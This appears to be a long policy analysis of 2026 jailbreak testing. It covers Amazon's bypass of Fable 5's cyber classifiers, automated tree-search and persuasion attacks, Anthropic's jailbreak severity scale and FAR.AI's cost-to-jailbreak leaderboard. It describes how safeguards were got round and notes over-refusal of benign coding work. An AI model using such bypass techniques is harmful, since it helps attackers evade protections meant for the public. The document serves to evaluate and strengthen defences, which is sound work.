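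The comparison with weaker models is weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers had used code with known flaws, and a weaker model can match a stronger one on easy material. A more informative test would apply the technique to code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. If Fable 5 repaired those too, the technique would be serious even though the original examples were not. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published account describes comparisons only on the flaws in Amazon's report.

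The exploit demonstration also does not fit well with Anthropic's description of the finding as a borderline case within the safety margin. The list Anthropic published in July classes finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk and repairing simple or known flaws as benign, but it puts developing exploits in the high-risk group that the classifiers are supposed to block. The classifiers appear to have let an exploit through, although the failure is unimportant in practice because eight other models could write the same code.

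Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. According to Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, she agreed that the technique was easy but did not consider it a bypass of the safeguards. She argued that defenders need AI models to repair code and test the repairs, and that any attempt to block this would only weaken the model for defence. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report.

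About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised it. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are very good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the order deprived defenders of a useful tool while Chinese models were improving. They also mentioned that Fable 5's safeguards were so aggressive that security professionals had joked about them on launch day.

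Moussouris had read the report, so her assessment is more valuable than most of the commentary. But Anthropic chose her, and the signatories are mainly experts in defence, where an overcautious classifier does the most damage. Kahn relayed an Axios report that one unnamed source objected to her because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". That objection doesn't address her technical argument.

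The public evidence favours Anthropic on whether Amazon's examples were dangerous. Whether they were signs of a more serious problem is harder to judge, because most of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and Moussouris, and most of what it knows about the government's reasoning comes from unnamed officials. By Anthropic's account, the directive contained no specific details of the security concern, and if the government had evidence of a broader jailbreak, it did not share it with the company.

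### The new classifier and the return

Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a classifier that targets the behaviour in the report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this tradeoff, because attackers and defenders make very similar requests to repair code. To prevent a behaviour it considered low-risk, Anthropic was now blocking more of the work that its July list describes as benign.

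The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This endorsement is important because the same department had sent the order, and it implies that the Amazon technique had not shown the original safeguards to be weak overall. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't include CAISI's methods, hours of testing or success rates, so outsiders can't tell what the researchers meant by "strong".

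The government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to future models and to the safeguards, and started work with other companies on a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

### What 99% proves

Anthropic's figure is evidence that the company fixed the problem Amazon reported. The strength of that evidence depends on how many attempts Anthropic tested and how much they varied, but its announcement doesn't specify either. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier blocks at least 99% of attempts, a developer would need to test 299 varied attempts without a failure. If Anthropic's attempts were small variations on Amazon's wording, the result might not apply to the same request in very different words.

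If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 69 attempts would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring might detect the blocked attempts before one succeeded, and the answer the attacker obtained might be useless, so the risk from this technique is probably small.

The figure proves very little about techniques that nobody has reported. Suppose ten techniques work against a classifier and the developer knows about nine. It retrains the classifier until it blocks each of the nine 99% of the time. Every test built from those nine will show a block rate of about 99%, but an attacker who tries all ten will still get through with the tenth.

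Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran the model on a benchmark for developing exploits, and the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or 99.3%. Those attempts did not disguise their purpose. Amazon's researchers still got past the safeguards.

A developer can get better evidence by leaving whole families of attack out of the training data and testing the classifier on those. Anthropic did something similar for Opus 4's classifiers, training on earlier attacks and testing on later ones. A developer could also report how long skilled testers needed to find a new technique after the repair. Anthropic's announcement includes neither result for the June classifier. The company did open a new bounty for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, through which testers might find some of the unknown techniques. FAR.AI's failure to break the model in July is mildly encouraging, but the technique that a jailbreaker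 withheld that month remains unchecked.

### An attack with 7,826 harmful requests

An independent study first published in June offers a broader test than either of the disputed claims. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used an AI attacker to try to get models to answer 7,826 harmful requests covering ten kinds of harm. He first tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and some months later added Fable 5.1, Fable 5's successor. He counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, agreed that it was.

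Fable 5 gave 620 harmful answers in about 66,000 attempts. The most successful method was a tree search, in which the attacker writes several versions of a prompt and refines the promising ones. A second method reworded each request once, using ordinary persuasion. Older tricks such as encoding the request almost never worked.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
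| Success rate of persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Success rate on cybersecurity requests, both methods | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Attempts that drew any reply, both methods | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success rate of tree search when the model replied | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

Only six of Fable 5's 620 harmful answers concerned cybersecurity, compared with 289 of 1,315 for Opus 4.8. Most of Fable 5's other harmful answers involved subjects outside the new classifiers' scope, such as misinformation and insults. The safeguards therefore worked well against cheap automated attacks in the area Anthropic had worked hardest to protect, though they had been less effective against the UK institute's experts. The study has no separate category for biological or chemical weapons, so it provides little evidence about the classifiers for those subjects.

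The tree search got harmful answers from Opus 4.8, the fallback model, on 11.4% of cyber requests, so an attacker blocked by Fable 5 may sometimes still get an answer from Opus 4.8. Anthropic considers this acceptable because Opus 4.8 is weaker and was already on sale.

Much of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search came from replying less often. When it did reply, its answers were harmful almost as often as Opus 4.8's. The lower success rate still reflects real protection, because a safeguard is supposed to prevent replies to such requests. But the result suggests that a developer could lose some of that protection by narrowing the safety margin, without changing the model's training.

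Persuasion succeeded about 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, and Fable 5.1's higher reply rate explains little of the difference. Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, so he treats the size of the increase as uncertain. Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Both findings can be correct, since a model can give many more mildly harmful answers without giving a catastrophic one. Developers still can't assume that test results for one version apply to the next.

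The absolute success rates depend heavily on how many judges must agree that an attack worked. Across the two methods, attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 4.45% of the time if one judge's vote was enough and 0.82% if all five had to agree. Fable 5 was the most robust of the three models under every voting rule. Nobody has checked a large sample of the answers by hand, and the study did not measure whether the answers would help anyone cause harm.

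### The pause in November

Anthropic released another successor, Fable 5.2, to the public on 9 November 2026. At the end of the month, Amodei announced that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. In an essay quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), he explained that Anthropic had found its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", and that the pause will last until the classifiers improve.

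Amodei also announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He said no specific security incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The training delay concerns security and the model's own behaviour, unlike the release pause, which is about what users might do with a finished model.

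A rising standard makes sense. If a jailbreak of the next model would let attackers do three times as much damage, the safeguards would have to let through a third as many attacks just to keep the expected harm the same. In June Anthropic had dealt with uncertainty about its classifiers by widening the safety margin, so that it could release Fable 5 without waiting for better classifiers, but this time it chose to wait.

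In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that misuse risk depends on the safeguards developers put in place and on "how they test them". The reason he gave for the pause includes no success rate, number of expert hours or limit on false positives, so outsiders can't tell from it how far short the classifiers fell or what test result would be good enough to end the pause.

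## A proposed scale for how severe a jailbreak is

After the dispute that took Fable 5 offline, Anthropic concluded that the AI industry had no consistent way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Quartz (2026) reported that the company was working on a common rubric with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In early July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that give attackers nothing new, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Anthropic hopes the scale will let developers and governments discuss a jailbreak in the same terms.

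### What the classifiers should block

Whether a bypass matters depends on what the safeguards were supposed to stop. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four classes.

| Class | Reason for the class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Helps attackers far more than defenders | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data | Block everything |
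| High-risk dual use | Security professionals do this work, but it imitates a real attack | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better restrict access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Helps defenders more than attackers | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
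| Benign use | Little or no chance of abuse | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware, responding to incidents | Allow, so any block is a false positive |

These classifiers cover neither cryptocurrency theft nor fraud that doesn't involve malware. Anthropic also doesn't count it as a cyber jailbreak when someone gets the model to reveal its standing instructions.

Searching for software flaws falls into either the high-risk or the low-risk class, depending on what other models can do. If a rival releases a better model, the same search can move from high-risk to low-risk. The severity scale also depends on what other models can do.

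### From four scores to a level

Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes. Two describe what the attacker gains, and two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
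| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

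The scale covers hacking expertise under capability gain and expertise in using language models under ease of weaponization. A jailbreak that produces ten possible exploits, only one of which works, scores lower on capability gain because the attacker still needs an expert to identify the one that works.

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. If "several" means three, a CJS-4 finding is 27 times as serious as a CJS-1 finding.

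Adding the scores makes sense on a logarithmic scale because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying, and the damage a jailbreak can do depends roughly on how much it helps with each task multiplied by how many tasks it works on and how many people can use it. This is also why a zero on capability gain ends the scoring and makes the finding CJS-0. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do does no extra damage, however many people use it. Without this rule, a public prompt that reliably produced textbook material on many subjects would get a high total from top marks on the other three axes.

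According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), Anthropic's example of the most severe level, CJS-4, is a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Its example of the least severe level, CJS-0, is a database attack that the model could have taken from common tutorials.

Reviewers may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it because a particular output is very dangerous, the jailbreak can't be fixed soon, or it is worse when combined with another unfixed weakness. This rule is a sensible precaution for a company that grades its own product, since commercial pressure mostly favours a lower grade.

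### The same behaviour in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a logging component that a huge number of Java programs use. It imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw in December 2021, the month it became public, and assumes that no other tool could have found it then. The capability gain would be large and the level high.

If a jailbroken model found Log4Shell today, the finding would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects it and the capability gain would be zero. The model would still have done the same thing as one that found Log4Shell before scanners could detect it. A CJS level therefore means little without a date and a list of the tools the graders used for comparison.

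### Scoring an invented jailbreak

Suppose a tester finds a way of wording requests that gets a model to write working exploits for several types of flaw in web software. For simplicity, assume every axis runs from 0 to 4 and the levels divide the total evenly: 1 to 4 is CJS-1, 5 to 8 is CJS-2, 9 to 12 is CJS-3, and 13 to 16 is CJS-4.

The jailbreak saves a professional a few days, but existing tools can do part of the work, so it gets 2 for capability gain. It gets 2 for breadth because it works on several types of flaw but doesn't help with other stages of an attack. It usually works by the third try and takes little skill with language models, so it gets 3 for ease of weaponization. The tester tells only the developer, so it gets 0 for discoverability.

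| Situation | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tester reports it privately | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 | CJS-2 |
| Somebody else posts it online | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 | CJS-3 |
| A widely available rival model writes the same exploits on request | 0 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | None | CJS-0 |

The jailbreak stays at CJS-2 only until somebody else finds and publishes it, which the developer can't control. The grade also depends on who assigns it. If one grader scored every axis one point higher than another did, their levels would be one step apart. Before anyone bases decisions on the scale, several people should independently score the same set of jailbreaks and publish how far they disagree.

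### Narrow but grave findings

Adding the axis scores can understate the severity of a narrow jailbreak with a terrible result. Suppose a jailbreak in 2021 had revealed only Log4Shell. It might have scored 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 2 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability. Under the assumed bands, the total of 6 makes it CJS-2, although anyone who had that answer could have broken into a vast number of systems. A public, easy prompt that worked on many tasks but helped only slightly with each would score 1, 4, 4 and 4 on the same axes, and its total of 13 would make it CJS-4.

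Anthropic anticipated this problem, and its first example of a reason to raise the level is a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. But reviewers can choose not to raise it, so the worst narrow findings could still be rated too low. An automatic rule would be safer. For example, any jailbreak with the top score for capability gain could start at CJS-3, whatever its other scores.

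Another problem is that, under the zero rule, the public prompt would drop from CJS-4 to CJS-0 if graders lowered its capability gain from 1 to 0. The ban on lowering a level doesn't prevent this, because it applies only after graders have scored the axes. The scale might not have settled the dispute over Amazon's finding, because the two sides disagreed about its capability gain.

### When existing tools improve

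Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools focuses the score on help that attackers can't get elsewhere, but the score can then fall even when nobody has fixed anything. An attacker may switch to a less protected model, such as the two that *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports were broken for under $300 each. If jailbroken rivals count as existing tools, one company's weak safeguards lower the severity scores of every other company's jailbreaks.

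Small gains can also add up without any jailbreak getting a high score. Suppose each new model, once jailbroken, makes attackers 20% more productive than the best tool already available, and graders give each jailbreak a 1 for capability gain. After ten such models, attackers would be about six times as productive as at the start.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, describes the choice of a baseline as an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology keeps the baseline from drifting by always comparing a model with the tools of 2021, but a fixed baseline eventually makes ordinary software look alarming. Graders could report capability gain against both today's tools and those of a fixed date. The first score would show how much a fix would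 achieve now, and the second how far attackers' abilities had grown.

### Who grades, and in which fields

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale, but they object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models. A company that advertises how well its model withstands attacks has a reason to understate the severity of a successful one. They want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for a specialist to apply, and to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a company overrode the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the override would appear in published statistics.

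Anthropic's reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 allows some outside checking. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also report it to other affected companies and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, so a researcher who disagrees with a grade can eventually argue the case in public.

A government could do the grading instead. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS a few days before Anthropic's draft, recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and assess their severity. Its scale has four axes, and three are close to Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.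 The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for this, although single answers were much easier to get than long tasks in the UK institute's tests of Fable 5.

A shared grader would also make it easier to compare companies. Kahn (2026), in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'*, judged the UK institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 to be at least as severe as the ones that led to export controls on Fable 5. If the same people had scored both sets of jailbreaks, readers could check that judgement axis by axis.

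The CJS scale covers only cybersecurity, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to agree on similar scales for other catastrophic risks. A scale for biology would need different criteria as well as different examples. Anthropic gives its top score for capability gain to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, but its safeguards against biological weapons are mainly meant to stop novices. A jailbreak that guided a beginner through steps every virologist knows might score low for capability gain, even though those safeguards exist to prevent it.

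### What software security learned from CVSS

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. According to the bug-bounty company Intigriti, the non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams owns CVSS, and the current version considers both how easily attackers can exploit a flaw and what damage would follow. The basic CVSS score rates the flaw itself and does not depend on what other tools can do, whereas CJS rates the help that an attacker gets from the model. Log4Shell therefore still has the maximum CVSS score of 10 that it received in 2021, while finding it with a jailbroken model has fallen to CJS-0.

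CVSS gave companies a common language, but many also used it to decide what to repair first, and it worked badly for that. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research in which choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a decision framework instead.

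The draft CJS scale has the same gap, because none of its axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak. A developer that hosts its own model can help fill this gap by searching its traffic for the technique and publishing the result next to the severity level. The search would miss some use, but even one confirmed attack should change which jailbreaks the developer fixes first.

Resilient Cyber also points out that a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is far less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers, even if the technique is identical. It argues that an independent body should own any jailbreak scale, preferably OWASP, a security organisation that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that OWASP project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic called its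 scale an early draft and asked for feedback, but is not known to have answered these criticisms individually.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style jailbreak rating. It grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Those criteria closely resemble Anthropic's, so the proposal probably builds on the July draft. A shared scale would be better than one owned by a single company, but the forum's members would still be grading their own models unless they appointed someone else to do it.

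### Tying levels to a release

A severity level affects a release only if someone has decided beforehand what each level requires. CNAS proposes that the government match its response to a jailbreak's severity, from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities or cutting off public access. A developer could adopt a similar rule, such as the invented one below.

| Worst unrepaired finding | Before release | After release |
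|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 or CJS-1 | Release | Repair in a routine update |
| CJS-2 | Release once a repair is in place | Repair within ten days |
| CJS-3 | Delay until fresh testers fail to get around the repair | Repair within two days, or block that kind of request entirely |
| CJS-4 | Delay until an outside body has retested the safeguards | Suspend public access until the repair works |

Under this rule, the developer would have ten days to fix the hypothetical exploit-writing jailbreak, but only two once someone posted it. Anthropic would also have had to grade the UK institute's partial success against Fable 5 before launch and act on the grade. In June, it instead disclosed the result and released the model.

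The developer should finalize the list of comparison tools before testing starts. Otherwise, a company facing a costly delay could look for a tool that reduces the capability gain to zero. For the same reason, the people who assign the scores should not be responsible for the launch date.

The rule also needs a minimum amount of testing, because a developer that barely looks for jailbreaks will find few severe ones. It could require experts to spend 300 hours attacking the safeguards without finding a jailbreak rated CJS-3 or above. By the 3/*N* rule, whose weaknesses apply here too, this would give 95% confidence that such experts find a severe jailbreak less than once per 100 hours. Such a condition, if published, could also determine when a pause like Anthropic's in November 2026 should end.

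## FAR.AI's estimate of what it costs to jailbreak each model

In July 2026 FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak, which a severity scale doesn't measure because it grades jailbreaks that have already been found. FAR.AI attacked four companies' leading models in the same way and estimated the cost at about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This kind of comparison is useful because developers otherwise describe their safeguards in their own terms, usually against their own previous model, but it is much better evidence of weak safeguards than of strong ones.

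### Sampling from 100 million jailbreaks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, and the rest strengthen it, disguise it or follow it up. They combine into more than 100 million variants, which is too many to run, so the researchers drew 1,000 at random and had one experienced red teamer put together another 500.

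FAR.AI tested the variants on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests are technical questions that outside specialists had reviewed, and the other half openly state a harmful aim. The researchers first tried each variant on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, they tested it on all 72. They called a variant universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

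That is a lower standard than Anthropic set in its 2025 bounty, which required a universal jailbreak to work on all ten questions. Without retries, a jailbreak that works 75% of the time would get an attacker through all twenty independent steps in the earlier example about 0.3% of the time.

An AI grader scored each answer on how fully it complied, how relevant it was, and how many items it contained from a checklist of harmful details. The team checked the grader against human judgements of 600 answers. The grader counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones, so the counts below are probably too low.

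| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided variants | Average spending per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | No find; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | No find; estimated at over $14,000 |

The expert red teamer's results are more alarming than the prices. About 77% of the variants the expert put together were universal for Grok 4.5 in some domain, compared with 6% of the random ones, so someone with similar experience would probably succeed against Grok on the first try. The expert's share for Gemini was 46%.

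The expert mostly had higher success rates in the domains where random search also succeeded more often. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer can therefore use a cheap random search to find the domains where its safeguards are weak before paying for experts.

### The gap in biology

Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology. One likely reason is that their developers guard biology separately. When Timm and colleagues sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, Gemini's service blocked at least 97% of them before the model wrote anything, and Grok's blocked more than 80%. Gemini's service blocked none of the cyber requests this way.

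The grader may also have missed some universal jailbreaks in biology, where it failed to detect a third of the real jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would have scored about 67% and failed the 75% test. The misses can't have been that even, because the same procedure found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cybersecurity, where the grader missed only 11% of real jailbreaks.

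Grok 4.5 was no safer than its predecessor overall. The ten biology jailbreaks were gone, but the researchers found at least as many universal jailbreaks as before in every other domain. Even without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once when the researchers asked each one ten times. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini each answered one, and Fable 5 answered none.

### How a jailbreak gets a price

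FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 figures by dividing what it had spent on queries to a model during the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found.

An attacker needs only one, so an appendix to the report also estimates the cost of the first find. It imagines someone who tries variants in random order, tests each on eight requests, and runs the promising ones on a larger sample of 103. The expected cost is roughly

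*c* × (8 + 95*s*) × (1/*u*) × *d*

where *c* is the average price of a query, *s* is the share of variants that pass the quick check, *u* is the average chance that a variant passes both checks, and *d* is a correction for similar variants. Suppose a query costs five cents, one variant in ten passes the quick check, and one in fifty passes both. The attacker then needs 17.5 queries per variant on average, or about 88 cents, and has to try about 50 variants, so the first universal jailbreak costs about $44 before the correction. Without the quick check it would cost about $258. (These inputs are invented.)

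With FAR.AI's data, the method gives a cost of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini, leaving out biology. Skipping the quick check raises these costs by a factor of five to eleven. Timm and colleagues also varied the other settings, and the order of the models never changed.

The correction *d* is debatable. It raises the estimated cost when the successful variants resemble each other, on the assumption that similar variants reflect fewer separate weaknesses. The number of weaknesses matters to a developer who has to fix them, but an attacker who picks variants at random will find a working one just as quickly whether or not the working ones are similar.

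The report doesn't support the claim in FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that $58 is enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. A jailbreak counted if it was universal in a single domain. Most of the jailbreaks found by the random search worked in only one domain, and none worked in biology. The post also gives $24 for Grok in cybersecurity, but that is the average spending per jailbreak found. The expected cost of finding the first one in that domain is $206.

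These prices cover only the queries and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The formula leaves out the attacker's time and the work of getting new accounts after a ban, which the UK institute's example safety case treats as a large part of the cost. However, only the first attacker has to pay, because anyone who is given a working jailbreak gets it for free. FAR.AI presents the figures as a way to compare models, and they are more reliable for that than as prices.

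### What zero out of 1,000 shows

If no variant works, *u* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. The researchers instead assume the highest success rate that the result allows, using the same 3/*N* rule as for human testing hours, where *N* is now the number of variants. This gives a lower bound of about $14,200.

The bound depends heavily on how long FAR.AI searched. If it had tried twice as many variants and still found nothing, the bound would have roughly doubled, even though the model would have been no harder to jailbreak. The appendix gives the same $14,200 for all 12 combinations of model and domain where FAR.AI found no jailbreak, including Grok and Gemini in biology, so the figure can't show whether Fable 5 is better protected than GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also a bound on the average cost. If the true success rate were as high as the result allows, half of all attackers would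 find a jailbreak for less than about $9,800.

The statistics are sounder here than in a bug bounty, where people choose their own attacks and learn as they go. FAR.AI drew its variants at random from a set it had defined in advance. With no successes in 1,000 draws, the researchers' 95% confidence interval has an upper limit of 0.38%, so we can be fairly confident that fewer than about 0.4% of the variants in this set would pass FAR.AI's test against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

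But if 0.38% of 100 million variants worked, the set would contain 380,000 universal jailbreaks. The limit also applies only to that set and to that week's model versions and settings. It doesn't cover jailbreaks that use a building block outside the original 67. The expert's 500 failures can't go into the formula because they weren't a random sample, but they may be more reassuring than the limit, since the same list worked so often on the other two models.

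### Attacks that adapt

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to what the target model does. Every variant was fixed in advance, including any follow-up messages. It also tested models only in chat, not as agents working on long tasks.

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because of the cost of running one for every variant and request. It acknowledges that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-protected models, where fixed attacks tend to fail, so the omission matters most for the two models that passed. One adaptive method it names is the automated attack by Davies and colleagues, which had already beaten classifiers that Anthropic had deployed. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

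Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* illustrates how much a fixed test can miss. It compared single prompts with attacks that continued over several turns on 15 models. The success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4. The two models were about equally resistant to single prompts, but the longer attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. Three Amazon models, however, resisted the longer attacks better than the single prompts.

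GPT-5.6 may be an example. FAR.AI found no jailbreaks with its fixed attacks a few days after the model's launch, but the UK institute's experts had broken its cyber safeguards in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI made repairs, but the experts still expected further testing to reveal more jailbreaks.

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), each took under 12 hours to produce a feasible plan for either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. The tested models predate Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and physical attacks on the grid are outside the domains that developers guard most closely. The published summary also doesn't specify which product produced which plan. Even so,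 a customer who read only FAR.AI's ranking might have expected two of the four to refuse.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with its results. To meet version 1.0, a developer must deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered combination of the 67 building blocks reliably gets the model to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires nothing new, since several developers already run defences that stop these attacks and have described them publicly. These defences include filters on requests and answers, and monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal activity.

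Failing the standard is strong evidence of weak safeguards, because the attacks are cheap and other companies have stopped them, but passing is much weaker evidence of strong safeguards. Suppose that half of all models have safeguards that would also withstand adaptive attacks, and that all of these models pass, along with 40% of the rest. A model that fails would then certainly have weak safeguards, but a model that passes would still have a 29% chance of having them. FAR.AI likewise says that a pass does not certify that a model is secure.

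A pass will also become less informative over time. Developers can train their classifiers on combinations of the known building blocks. This would really improve the safeguards, but a pass would become weaker evidence that they can stop attacks built from anything else. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He has a point, since the researchers aimed for realistic harmful requests, avoided the most extreme ones, and didn't check whether the answers were accurate. Their outside experts also disagreed about whether some of the chemistry and explosives requests were clearly harmful. But when asked to classify the requests, all four models rated practically every one as harmful, and Gemini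 normally refused them. Its safeguards were evidently meant to block these requests and failed to, even if the harm from each failure is uncertain.

A more serious gap is that FAR.AI didn't measure how often safeguards block harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would do perfectly on its leaderboard. Fable 5's service blocked 100% of the plain harmful requests in every domain before the model replied, but at the time Anthropic was also blocking almost all biology questions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores models on answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones, including under common jailbreaks. A buyer would need results for both harmful and harmless requests.

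### Attackers can choose the weakest model

FAR.AI argues that an attacker who meets a refusal will probably try another model, so everyone's safety depends heavily on the model with the weakest safeguards that attackers can access. Some attackers do switch, including the Zhipu employees who gave up on Fable. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found evidence that members of Boko Haram had used AI models from six companies.

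The simplest version of the argument is that an attacker will choose the model that costs the least to jailbreak. By FAR.AI's estimates, that is SpaceXAI's model, at $58. If Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times as hard to break, the lowest cost would not change. If SpaceXAI matched Anthropic, the lowest cost would rise only to $278, the estimate for Gemini.

People can draw two opposite conclusions from this. One is that a developer achieves little by being strict, so it might as well loosen its safeguards. OpenAI's framework partly allows for that view by making an exception when competitors have weaker safeguards. The other conclusion, which FAR.AI draws, is that all developers need to meet a common minimum standard. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require this standard when they buy AI services and use it to decide which models need the most testing.

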